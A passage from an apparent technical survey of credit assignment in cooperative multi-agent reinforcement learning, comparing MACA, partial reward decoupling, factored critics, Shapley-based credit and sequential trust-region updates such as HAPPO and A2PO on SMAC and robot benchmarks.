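The mixture isn't designed to minimise noise from teammates. In the sum-of-choices game with equal weights, agent $i$'s signal contains two thirds of the choice of each teammate in its group and one third of every other teammate's, while COMA's exact baseline would remove teammates' choices entirely. Zhao and Xie argue that baselines in this family tend to lie above the minimum-variance baseline late in training. A high baseline makes sampled actions look worse, which could keep the policy from settling too early.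 But this argument applies equally to MAPPO's baseline, so it can't explain why a mixture would do better.

### MACA against MAPPO

Zhao and Xie put all their methods into one MAPPO framework and trained each with five seeds, for 8 million steps on most SMAC maps and 10 million on SMACv2. These are mean win rates in per cent:

| Task | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25m | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
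| 5m_vs_6m | 87.0 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 0.9 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 100.0 | 87.0 | 98.8 | 3.0 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 2.0 |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 2.5 |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 62.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| Average of five SMAC maps | 96.9 | 90.5 | 94.1 | 1.1 |
| Average of six SMACv2 tasks | 71.8 | 47.0 | 40.7 | 2.9 |

MACA's gains are small on SMAC, where several methods already win nearly every battle, and large on SMACv2. MACA did better than MAPPO on one of three particle tasks and about the same on the other two. It took 16.7 hours to train on 5m_vs_6m, compared with 15.1 for MAPPO.

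MAPPO could probably have performed better here, because the published settings use the environment-provided state, one of the weaker critic inputs on SMAC. With the feature-pruned state, Yu and colleagues' MAPPO had a median win rate of 89% on 5m_vs_6m, slightly above MACA's mean. No such figure is available for the SMACv2 tasks, where MACA's lead is largest.

The ablations separate the new critic from the new baseline. Every row below except MAPPO uses MACA's critic architecture.

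| Baselines used | 5m_vs_6m | protoss_10_vs_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Team, group and individual (MACA) | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| Team and group | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| Team and individual | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| Group and individual | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Team only | 79.2 | 55.8 |
| Group only | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Individual only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MAPPO with its usual critic | 75.2 | 53.0 |

The new critic with only the team baseline improved on MAPPO by 4.0 and 2.8 points, so most of MACA's gain came from the mixed baseline rather than the transformer.

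It is less clear why the mixture works. On 5m_vs_6m, no pair of baselines did better than using the team baseline alone, yet all three together added 8 points. If each baseline removed its own share of the noise, the pairs should give part of the gain. The pairs helped somewhat on the Protoss task, but results varied a lot between seeds. Fixing the weights at one third each would show how much of the gain comes from the CMA-ES search, and shuffling the advantages among the agents would show how much comes from variation alone.

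The near-zero result for the individual baseline also calls for caution, because the team-only and individual-only versions may have estimated the chosen action's value differently. If they estimated it in the same way, only noise, clipping and normalisation could make their results differ, and it is hard to see how these would turn 79% into 1%. The published settings switch on GAE, and the team-only version, which Zhao and Xie describe as MAPPO with a new critic, presumably uses it.

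If the individual version used the critic's $Q$ instead, the critic's design would be a serious handicap. Its last layer is linear in the state embedding and the action probabilities. Taken literally, this makes $Q$ the sum of a state term and separate action terms, and subtracting the baseline cancels the state term. Firing at a particular enemy would then earn the same credit whether that enemy was nearly dead or at full health. The result is therefore weak evidence against individual baselines in general, and GPAE did well with one once it used sampled rewards over many steps.

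Zhao and Xie also mention relative overgeneralisation as a possible reason for COMA's failure. But this can't explain why COMA does worse than MAPPO, because MAPPO has the same weakness.

### Dropping the rewards of irrelevant teammates

All of MACA's baselines keep the full team reward, whereas partial reward decoupling removes some teammates' rewards from an agent's signal. It needs a separate reward $r^j$ for each agent, although the goal is still to maximise their sum.

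Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, write agent $i$'s gradient as a sum over all the agents' future rewards. If agent $i$'s action doesn't affect agent $j$'s expected future reward, that reward's contribution to the gradient averages to zero, so leaving it out adds no bias. In their factory example, robot 1 puts wheels on a conveyor belt, robot 2 puts car bodies on it, and robot 3 assembles them. Robot 1's gradient can leave out robot 2's reward but not robot 3's.

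Dropping teammates' rewards can reduce variance much more than a baseline does. In the repeated sum-of-choices game with sixteen agents, a counterfactual baseline removed only 11% of the variance. If each agent's choice is treated as that agent's own reward, dropping the teammates' rewards removes 94%, because it also removes the variance from their later choices.

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, brought the idea to MAPPO. A critic predicts each agent's future reward and uses attention weights to decide how much of each teammate's action to take into account. If agent $j$'s prediction gives agent $i$'s action a weight below a small threshold, the algorithm treats $j$ as irrelevant to $i$. Write $R_i(s)$ for the agents that remain, including $i$ itself. The one-step error becomes

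$$\delta^i_t = \sum_{j\in R_i(s_t)} r^j_t + \gamma V_i(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}_{-i,t+1}) - V_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_{-i,t}),$$

where $V_i$ predicts the summed returns of the agents in $R_i$. GAE and clipping then work as usual. A soft version has no threshold and multiplies each teammate's reward by its attention weight.

Kapoor and colleagues tested these versions on seven tasks with five seeds each, including three StarCraft-like battles. The soft version generally did best, and only QMIX beat it, on one task. In a navigation task with three teams of eight, where agents lose reward only for colliding with teammates, the trained critic gave noticeable attention only to agents on the same team. Gradients measured on the same policies also lacked MAPPO's spikes in variance.

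The comparison with MAPPO changes both the rewards each agent is credited with and the baseline. If every teammate is relevant, the formula above is the same as GPAE's on fresh data, so part of the gain could come from including the teammates' actions in the baseline. Freed and colleagues' earlier experiments better isolate the effect of dropping rewards, because their shared version differed only in keeping all the reward terms. With 30 agents in pairs, dropping terms cut the gradient variance by more than a factor of ten late in training. The lead over the shared version was also much larger with three separate teams of eight than with a single group of eight in which every collision affected the others.

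### What a wrong exclusion costs

Counting an irrelevant teammate's reward only adds noise, but excluding a relevant teammate's reward biases the gradient, and more data can't correct this. If a shortcut raises an agent's reward by 1 and lowers an excluded teammate's by 5, the agent learns to take it. Freed and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every agent counts only its own reward. When each agent's reward depended on its partner's progress toward a goal, the agents made almost no progress. Freed and colleagues therefore set the threshold for excluding teammates to zero at first and raised it slowly over 15,000 episodes, to give the critic time to learn who affects whom.

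The MAPPO version has a further problem because it picks the set again at every step. Suppose that in the gate example the 10 is the teammate's own reward. When the agent opens the gate, the teammate is relevant, so the set includes it. One step later, when the 10 arrives, the agent can no longer affect the teammate, so the set excludes the teammate and the agent's sum omits the 10. The agent then prefers the workbench. Freed and colleagues' original method avoids this by using the set from the time of the action for the whole sum. The one task on which QMIX won requires agents to hold doors open for others, though that may be a coincidence.

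The soft version can also make agents somewhat selfish, because each agent's own reward always has a weight of 1. If seven relevant teammates each have a weight of one seventh, for example, the agent undercounts their rewards by a factor of seven. The soft version may still have performed well because the lower noise outweighed this bias, or because selfishness did little harm in the tasks tested. In the navigation task, both agents in a collision lose reward, so even a selfish agent has a reason to avoid collisions.

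Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent can ignore a teammate without introducing error. They assume the designer knows which agents affect each other's states, which observe each other, and which affect each other's rewards. From this they build a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Ignoring a teammate is exact if no path leads from the agent's current action to any of that teammate's later rewards.

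Such paths are easy to miss. Suppose the agents stand in a line, and each one affects the state of the next and observes the agent it affects. Influence travels down the line through the states and back up through the observations, so given enough time, every agent depends on every other. If all agents receive the same reward, as in SMAC, no agent whose action affects that reward can exclude any other agent.

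For such dense cases, Syed and Bai follow the paths for only a few steps. They tested this with an off-policy actor-critic method, not PPO. With 40 warehouses that all depended on each other, a two-step horizon gave the fastest learning and ended at −13.73, close to the exact version's −13.68. The best other method reached −14.72. In a 40-room heating task, a short horizon also saved time but scored −174, against −161 for the exact version.

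### Splitting a shared reward

Kapoor and colleagues also adapted their method to tasks with one team reward. They train a critic on the team's return and measure the average attention that all the agents give to agent $j$'s action. Agent $j$ receives a share of the return in proportion to that attention, and the algorithm then uses the shares as individual rewards.

Dividing the return by attention weights doesn't measure each agent's contribution. The critic computes the weights from the agents' states, so an agent gets the same share whether it fires or stands still. Every share is also a fraction of the same return, so adding up the shares of some agents only gives a smaller fraction of that return, with the same ratio of noise to signal.

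The version with split rewards still did consistently well on all seven tasks. The more likely reasons are the baseline that includes teammates' actions and the smaller updates for agents that have little influence at the time.

### Factored critics

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX build the team's value from one value per agent. VDN adds them up:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(o_i,a_i).$$

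QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network. As Amato explains, the network's weights can't be negative (its bias terms can), so the team's value still never falls when one of the $Q_i$ rises. Each agent can then pick its best action from its own $Q_i$, so agents need the mixing network only during training.

PPO-Sum and PPO-Mix use these critics in MAPPO's framework and give each agent the advantage

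$$\hat{A}_i = Q_i(o_i,a_i) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid o_i)\,Q_i(o_i,b).$$

With a sum, this equals COMA's advantage, since the teammates' terms cancel.

A sum can't represent the "either suffices" game, because the value of working depends on what the partner does, but the credit it gives can still be correct. If both agents work half the time, the best-fitting sum gives 1.25 when both work, 0.75 when one does and 0.25 when neither does. All these values are wrong, but each agent's advantage is +0.25 for working and −0.25 for idling, which equals its average advantage over the partner's behaviour. Every update is then 0.125 toward working, which is the correct gradient with no noise.

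This holds in general when the agents act independently in a given state and the critic fits data from their current policies. The best-fitting sum then gives each agent its own average advantage. With data from older policies, the fit averages over how the agents used to behave instead of how they behave now. If the partner in the old data worked 90% of the time, working would appear to add 0.1 instead of 0.5. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about non-linear value decomposition when agents learn only from stored data.

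Monotone mixing can represent the "either suffices" game but not every kind of coordination. In Hu and colleagues' game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, the first action is an agent's best choice if its partner also takes it and the worst otherwise. No single ranking of the agent's actions fits both cases, so monotone mixing cannot represent this game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists QTRAN and QPLEX as less restrictive methods, but describes QTRAN as harder to optimise and QPLEX as more complex.

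Another weakness of PPO-Mix is that the team's value doesn't fix the scale of the individual values. Doubling $Q_i$ and halving its mixing weight leaves the team's value unchanged but doubles agent $i$'s advantage. The relative sizes of the agents' updates can therefore depend on arbitrary details of training.

In Zhao and Xie's comparison, the factored critics were less reliable than MAPPO (win rates in per cent):

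| Task | MAPPO | PPO-Sum | PPO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25m | 99.5 | 68.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s5z | 96.5 | 0.5 | 97.5 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 50.5 | 44.1 | 57.0 |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 37.6 |
| Average of five SMAC maps | 90.5 | 54.1 | 45.3 |
| Average of six SMACv2 tasks | 47.0 | 31.6 | 43.7 |

The restriction on what a sum can represent is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a well-fitted sum gives the right credit. The formula also shares a weakness with COMA because it takes the chosen action's value from the critic. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) uses the sampled rewards instead, in a related problem where a single action has several parts. Its VDN-PPO method multiplies the GAE estimate for each part by a weight from the factored critic. Applying the same approach to separate agents would be a useful comparison with PPO-Sum.

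### Averaging over coalitions

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the team's result among its members. It considers groups of different sizes, called coalitions, and averages how much the result improves when the agent joins. Han, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control*, used it and two related averages as advantages in multi-agent PPO. They define the value $v(C)$ of a coalition $C$ as $Q$ when its members take their actual actions and everyone else takes a default action. Agent $i$'s credit is

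$$\psi_i = \sum_{c=0}^{n-1} p_c\; \mathbb{E}_{|C|=c}\big[\,v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\,\big],$$

where the expectation is over coalitions of $c$ teammates, all equally likely. The probabilities $p_c$ define the method:

- The Shapley value gives every size from 0 to $n-1$ the same probability.
- The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same probability, which favours middle sizes because there are more of them.
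- The leave-one-out value uses only the coalition of all the teammates. It is a difference reward computed with $Q$.

In the "either suffices" game, when both agents work and the default is to idle, each agent has a Shapley value of ½, whereas both have a counterfactual advantage of 0. Each of the three fridge carriers has a Shapley value of ⅓. In both examples, then, Shapley values do behave like shares of the success.

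But the fair shares can change the expected gradient, because some of the comparisons assume that teammates take default actions instead of following their policies. In the "either suffices" game with a partner who works half the time, working adds 0.5 to the expected reward, but its average Shapley credit is 0.75. If each working agent also reduces the team's reward by 0.6, the true benefit of working is −0.1, but the Shapley credit is +0.15, so the agent learns to work. The leave-one-out value avoids this problem because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Han and colleagues call all these credits "pseudo" advantages.

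Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, let agents outside the coalition follow their current policies instead of a default. With exact coalition values of this kind, the Shapley average would keep the expected gradient correct. Their method, CORA, instead divides the joint advantage by looking for credits that give each coalition at least its own expected advantage, or fall short by as little as possible. It also penalises very uneven credits.

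They illustrate this with a joint action whose advantage is −5, although agent 1's action is worth +5 on average and agent 2's is worth −5. A shared advantage discourages both actions. One allocation that fits their constraints gives agent 1 +2.5 and agent 2 −7.5, which are also the Shapley values. This allocation makes the individual sample more informative, but the shared advantage would also favour agent 1's action after enough samples. CORA computes its credits by solving an optimisation problem for each sample, so the resulting gradient estimates are not guaranteed to average to the true gradient.

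A full calculation needs the value of every coalition, which means 65,536 values per time step for sixteen agents. Both methods therefore sample coalitions at random. Han and colleagues found that sampling one coalition per agent at each step worked nearly as well as sampling five, probably because the sampling errors average out over millions of steps.

One network predicts the next state and another predicts the reward. A coalition's estimated value is the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted state. The simulated cheetah and ant learned faster and ended with higher rewards than under MAPPO's shared advantage. On the ant, the Banzhaf version reached a reward of 1,000 in about 50 training rounds, compared with about 150 for MAPPO, and finished at about 1,400, compared with about 1,100. On both robots, a version that took Shapley values from a learned $Q$ critic did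 worse than the version that used predicted states.

The leave-one-out value also beat MAPPO on both robots, so most of the gain may not require averaging over coalitions. Averaging mattered more on the cheetah, where the Shapley and Banzhaf versions did best and comparisons with all the other joints at rest did badly. On the ant, coalitions of every size worked well. Han and colleagues did not test a shared advantage computed from the same predicted states and rewards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from agent-specific credit and how much from the predictive model.

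## Updating agents one after another

Most of the methods described so far change the advantage each agent learns from but still update all agents at the same time. Each agent computes its update as if its teammates' policies were fixed, when they are changing too. Even with exact values and no noise, two updates that would each raise the team's return on their own can lower it when made together.

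### When two good steps lower the return

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a one-step game. Two agents each pick a number, and the team's reward is the product of the two. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and learns only the mean. Trust region methods limit how much a policy can change in one update, usually by capping the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies. The cap here is 0.5, so each mean can move by up to 1 per update.

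Agent 2 averages 0.25 at the start, so agent 1 does better with a higher number. Agent 1 averages −0.25, so agent 2 does better with a lower one. If each takes the largest step allowed, the results are:

| Who updates | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.19 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.19 |
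| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.94 |

A second simultaneous update returns both agents to where they started, and the cycle repeats. In the last row, agent 2 responds to agent 1's new mean of 0.75, so it moves up instead of down.

Smaller steps do less harm. With a KL limit of 0.01, each mean can move by only 0.14, and the first simultaneous update improves the expected reward from −0.06 to −0.01. After that, the two agents move back and forth, with the expected reward just below zero, until sampling noise ends the cycle. Agents that take turns reach a positive reward in the second round. A counterfactual baseline wouldn't help, because the expected gradients themselves point in opposite directions.

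### Reweighting the shared advantage

Kuba's team proposed two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, that update the agents in sequence. HATRPO limits each step by KL divergence, and HAPPO uses PPO's clipping. Both build on the advantage decomposition lemma, under which the agents' advantages, taken in sequence, add up to the joint advantage. If each agent improves its own term given the earlier agents' updated policies, the joint advantage also improves.

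A round of HAPPO goes like this:

1. The team collects a batch, and the algorithm computes one joint advantage $\hat{A}$ per step with GAE, as in MAPPO.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent runs PPO on $\hat{A}$, with several passes over the batch.
4. For every stored action of that agent, the algorithm computes the importance ratio under the agent's new policy and multiplies the advantage by it.
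5. The next agent runs PPO on the result, and so on through the team.

The $m$-th agent in the order therefore learns from

$$M_m = \hat{A}\,\prod_{k<m} \frac{\pi^k_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi^k_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid o_k)}.$$

Samples count for more when the earlier agents took actions that their new policies make more likely. In the product game, after agent 1's mean has moved to 0.75, a sample in which it picked 1.25 has a weight of 2.7, and one in which it picked −0.75 has a weight of 0.37. Averaging with these weights gives agent 2 the gradient it would have if agent 1 had already used its new policy when the team collected the data. Each agent gets a different signal, although the algorithm needs only one critic.

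The method assumes separate policies, since updating one agent in a shared network changes all the others. Kuba and colleagues also give an example of how parameter sharing can hurt performance. The agents are split into two fixed halves, and the team gets a reward of 1 if everyone in one half chooses 0 and everyone in the other chooses 1, and nothing otherwise. If all agents follow the same policy, they succeed with a probability of at most $2/2^n$, which is 0.8% for eight agents. However, a shared network can solve this game if it takes the agent's identity as an input.

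### The improvement guarantee

The theory behind both algorithms is a lower bound on the return after a full round:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L_m - C\,D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi^m_{\text{old}}, \pi^m_{\text{new}})\Big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_m$ is the expected gain from agent $m$'s term in the decomposition, given the earlier agents' new policies and the states that the old policies visit. $D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. An agent can make its bracket zero by keeping its old policy, so the bracket's maximum is at least zero. If every agent maximises its own bracket in turn, the return cannot fall.

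This requires the exact advantage of every joint action in every state. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, that all agents observe the state, and that each policy gives every action some minimum probability. If every possible update order also keeps a fixed chance of being drawn, the policies approach Nash equilibria, in which no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. The return at such an equilibrium can still be low. In Hu and colleagues' game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, avoiding the first action is an equilibrium, so sequential updates don't eliminate relative overgeneralisation.

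In practice, the steps are far too large for the guarantee to apply. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is about 40,000 times the largest advantage, and the first agent's bracket can be positive only if its KL divergence stays below about 0.000013. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses limits of 0.005 to 0.01 on simulated robots, several hundred times larger. HATRPO also limits the average divergence instead of the maximum, HAPPO's clipping sets no firm limit, and both estimate the advantage from samples and a learned $V$. The theorem gives a reason for updating in sequence, but it doesn't cover the training runs. HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost all the robots, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to its KL limit being closer to the theory.

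### Policy changes and credit

HAPPO's multiplier accounts for how teammates' policies have changed since the team collected the data, but it doesn't measure an agent's contribution to the sampled result. In the idle-partner game, suppose agent 1 updates first and raises its probability of working from 0.5 to 0.6. Agent 2's signal is then $1.2 \times 5 = +6$ when agent 1 worked and $0.8 \times (-5) = -4$ when it idled. Agent 2 still gets the same signal for left and right, and its updates are slightly noisier than before. If agent 2 had updated first, it would have received the usual ±5, so the difference comes only from the update order.

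Since the ratios are positive, the signal also has the same sign for every agent, as it does in MAPPO.

The two corrections can be combined by subtracting a counterfactual baseline from the joint value and then multiplying by the teammates' ratios, because neither the baseline nor the ratios depend on the agent's own action.

Wan, Lan and colleagues (2021) pursue a similar aim through credit assignment in *Multi-Agent Policy Optimization with Approximatively Synchronous Advantage Estimation*. They object that COMA trains each agent to cooperate with its partners' outdated policies, and they want to average each agent's counterfactual advantage over what its teammates will do after the update. The teammates' updated policies don't exist yet, so the method uses the current ones and clips every agent's update to keep the new policies close to them. In each state it samples ten joint actions,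 combines the agent's own action with each set of teammates' actions, and averages the ten credits.

This method can reduce noise considerably. In the game with cereal and milk, the variance of the credit for cereal would fall from 1 to 0.1, given an exact critic and independent samples. But the estimate does not account for changes in a teammate's policy, so in the product game the two agents would still move in opposite directions. The method also relies on a critic's values for combinations of actions, most of which never occurred. This was COMA's main difficulty.

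### When the ratios multiply

Under the old policies, each importance ratio averages 1. If $k$ teammates act independently and each ratio has variance $v$, the product of the ratios has variance $(1+v)^k - 1$. For sixteen teammates, this variance is 0.17 when $v = 0.01$, 3.6 when $v = 0.1$ and about 660 when $v = 0.5$.

Le and Ta found this growth in HAPPO. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the signal peaked at more than a million for agents late in the order. Sixteen ratios of 1.2, the usual upper clipping limit, multiply to only 18, which means many ratios must have gone far beyond the limit. This can happen because clipping doesn't pull back a ratio that has passed the limit, and updates from other samples can push it further.

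Clip-HAPPO and clip-HATRPO address this by capping the product at 1, so the mean square of an agent's signal can't exceed that of the plain advantage, however many agents were updated before it.

Coordinated PPO (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*) updates all agents at once, but at each gradient step it multiplies agent $i$'s counterfactual advantage by the current product of all its teammates' ratios. It clips this product both above and below to a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.1, then includes the agent's own ratio and clips again.

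The product game shows how each choice affects agent 2 after agent 1 has moved from −0.25 to 0.75. The correct gradient for agent 2 is then positive.

| Multiplier on agent 2's signal | Gradient for agent 2's mean | Mean square of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 1 |
| Full ratio | +0.75 | 2.72 |
| Ratio capped at 1 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.9–1.1 | −0.17 | 0.93 |

With the cap, agent 2's update keeps the right direction at a fifth of the strength, while with the narrow range agent 2 moves in the wrong direction. Agent 1's step is unusually large in this example, and the narrow range would distort agent 2's update much less after a small step.

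Le and Ta prove that, with exact advantages, the capped method approaches a Nash equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. The cap adds a bias that grows with how much the earlier agents have changed.

It is less clear that the variance limited HAPPO's performance. Clip-HAPPO only matched HAPPO on the humanoid, where the variance was highest, but outperformed it on a two-legged walker, where the variance peaked at about 10. One possible reason is that the training code caps the length of each gradient, which would limit the effect of the most extreme signals.

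The theory behind Coordinated PPO also has a gap. Wu and colleagues prove an improvement guarantee for a joint objective, then split that objective among the agents by writing the joint advantage as a weighted sum of counterfactual advantages. No such weights exist in the "either suffices" game when both agents work, because both counterfactual advantages are 0 but the joint advantage is 0.25.

### Teammates' later behaviour

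HAPPO's multiplier corrects only for the teammates' actions at the current step. The advantage is still calculated as if every agent followed its old policy afterwards. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that this leaves an error that the updating agent can't control. One agent's update can undo part of an earlier agent's gain, even if the theory guarantees that the whole round improves the return.

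Their method, agent-by-agent policy optimisation (A2PO), estimates the advantage again before each agent's turn:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda\min(1, R_{t+j})\Big)\delta_{t+k},$$

where $R_{t+j}$ is the product of the ratios of all agents updated so far. This is the same kind of truncation that GPAE uses for old data.

A2PO also clips the ratios twice, much like coordinated PPO. Agents early in the order get narrower clipping ranges because their changes affect every agent after them. With four agents, for instance, the ranges could be 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2. A2PO sets the order by alternately picking the agent with the largest average absolute advantage and a random agent.

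Wang and colleagues argue that A2PO has the tightest bound on the difference between the estimated and the actual return. If ten agents each shift 1% of their action probability and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound, in multiples of the largest advantage, is 40 for MAPPO, 36 for HAPPO and coordinated PPO, and 32 plus the error of its correction for A2PO. But the estimated gain from such an update is at most about 20, so none of these bounds guarantees an improvement. MAPPO's bound is also looser than necessary, because for small enough steps the error of simultaneous updates shrinks faster than the gain.

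In an ablation, adding the advantage correction to HAPPO improved it significantly, while a similar correction brought no general improvement to MAPPO or coordinated PPO. The correction therefore seems to matter mainly when agents update in sequence. A2PO still did better than the corrected HAPPO, probably because of its extra clipping.

### Results against MAPPO

Wang and colleagues compared four of these methods on SMAC in one codebase, with parameter sharing and the same tuning procedure for each. These are median win rates in per cent:

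| SMAC map | MAPPO | Coordinated PPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84.4 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84.4 | 84.4 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 37.5 | 93.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 51.6 | 98.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Average of nine maps | 88.7 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 96.9 |

A2PO has the strongest record against MAPPO of the methods in this section. HAPPO performed very poorly on two maps with mixed armies, but that result is less informative because parameter sharing violates the method's central assumption. Parameter sharing also violates A2PO's central assumption, so the improvement bounds can't explain A2PO's lead on these maps. In simulated five-a-side football, where agents had separate policies, A2PO averaged 9.0 goals, compared with 4.4 for coordinated PPO, 2.7 for HAPPO and 2.0 for MAPPO.

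The original evidence for HAPPO is harder to interpret. On three SMAC maps, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate. HATRPO and HAPPO clearly beat MAPPO on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, but they used separate policies while MAPPO shared one policy among different joints. Le and Ta gave every method separate policies and ran at least three seeds. Their clip-HAPPO did best overall on nine robot tasks and led on two of three SMAC maps, while MAPPO was slightly ahead on 27m_vs_30m. Their clip-HATRPO beat HATRPO on every robot task, but they describe it as only comparable to MAPPO. Separate policies may therefore account for much of HATRPO's original lead over MAPPO.

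Coordinated PPO did best in a game designed to punish failed coordination. Four agents each choose one of nine actions, and the team gets 50 if all four match, −50 if exactly three match and −40 otherwise. When three agents have nearly settled on an action and the fourth explores, the penalty makes all three less likely to choose that action again. As their probabilities of choosing it fall, the product of their ratios also falls, which weakens the penalty's effect. Over 100 runs, coordinated PPO earned clearly more than MAPPO. But it also uses counterfactual advantages, so the gain may not be due to the ratios. In Wang's comparison, its median equalled MAPPO's on five of the nine SMAC maps.

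Wan and colleagues compared their method mainly with COMA and value-based methods. Their method won 95% of battles on 3s5z, where COMA won none, but it also adds PPO's clipping, which could explain much of the difference.

Sequential updates make training slower. With 17 agents and five passes each, HAPPO makes 85 passes in sequence, whereas MAPPO with separate policies can update all the agents in parallel and takes only as long as five passes. A2PO also has to re-estimate the advantage for each agent. Collecting new data after every agent's update would remove the need for ratios, but it takes $n$ times as many environment steps. For large teams, Wang and colleagues kept A2PO's training time comparable by dividing the agents into blocks. If the agents in a block update together, their steps can conflict, as in MAPPO.

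## Kinds of task in which agent-specific credit helps

How much agent-specific credit can help depends on how the reward combines the agents' actions. For two agents that act independently in a given state, one can split the joint value into four parts:

$$Q(a_1,a_2) = V + f_1(a_1) + f_2(a_2) + g(a_1,a_2).$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the agents' own average advantages, and $g$ is the part that depends on the combination of actions. The shared advantage is $f_1 + f_2 + g$. Agent 1's counterfactual advantage is $f_1 + g$, because its baseline, the average over agent 1's own actions, is $V + f_2$. Both signals average to $f_1$ over agent 2's actions, so the counterfactual advantage removes the noise from $f_2$ but keeps the noise from $g$. In a larger team, it keeps only the parts of the value that involve agent $i$.

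### Separable contributions and redundant agents

If the reward is a sum of individual contributions, $g$ is zero and the counterfactual advantage removes all the noise from teammates' current actions. In the "either suffices" and "both needed" games, it removes half of that noise. The experiments fit this pattern. Difference rewards did best in Li and colleagues' 16-agent matrix game, where one agent's action counts at each step, and Freed and colleagues' method gained most when the agents formed separate teams.

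Agent-specific credit also helps when some agents are redundant. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* describes the classic rover problem, in which robots explore points of interest and only the closest observation of each point counts. Suppose one robot's observation of a point is worth 5, and a second robot's observation from further away would be worth 4. The difference reward is 1 for the first robot and 0 for the second. If the second robot moves to an unobserved point worth 3, its difference reward rises to 3. The team reward also rises by 3, but it changes with every other robot's movements as well, so the benefit of the move is harder to detect from the team reward.

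If both robots are equally close, both get a difference reward of 0, and both may leave at once. The shared advantage doesn't prevent this either, since it has the same expected gradient. Sequential updates would help, because the second robot would take the first one's departure into account.

### When one agent alone achieves nothing

Some tasks give a reward only when several agents do the right thing together. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a heavy table that takes three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it alone is doing the right thing, but its difference reward is zero because the team reward is zero with or without its effort. The same happens with two lifters. With four, each lifter's difference reward is zero again, because the other three would have moved the table without it.

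The shared reward is also zero when too few agents lift. A learned critic can't help before the first success, because it has been trained only on rewards of zero. Success by chance quickly becomes rare as the task requires more agents. If twelve robots each visit a point 10% of the time, independently, at least three are there together 11% of the time, but at least six are there together only 0.05% of the time.

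D++, which Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed for such tasks, asks what would happen if the agent had helpers just like itself. It adds $n$ imagined copies of agent $i$ and divides the improvement by $n$:

$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{G(\text{team plus } n \text{ copies of agent } i) - G(\text{team})}{n}.$$

The algorithm adds copies until the result is above zero, and uses the ordinary difference reward when that is larger. If moving the table is worth 12, an agent that lifts gets:

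| Agents lifting | Team reward | Difference reward | D++ | Signal used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6, with two copies | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12, with one copy | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this with twelve robots and ten points that each needed three or six robots to observe them. D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward. They trained the robots by evolutionary search, which mutates networks and keeps the best, so the result doesn't directly show how D++ would work in a policy gradient method.

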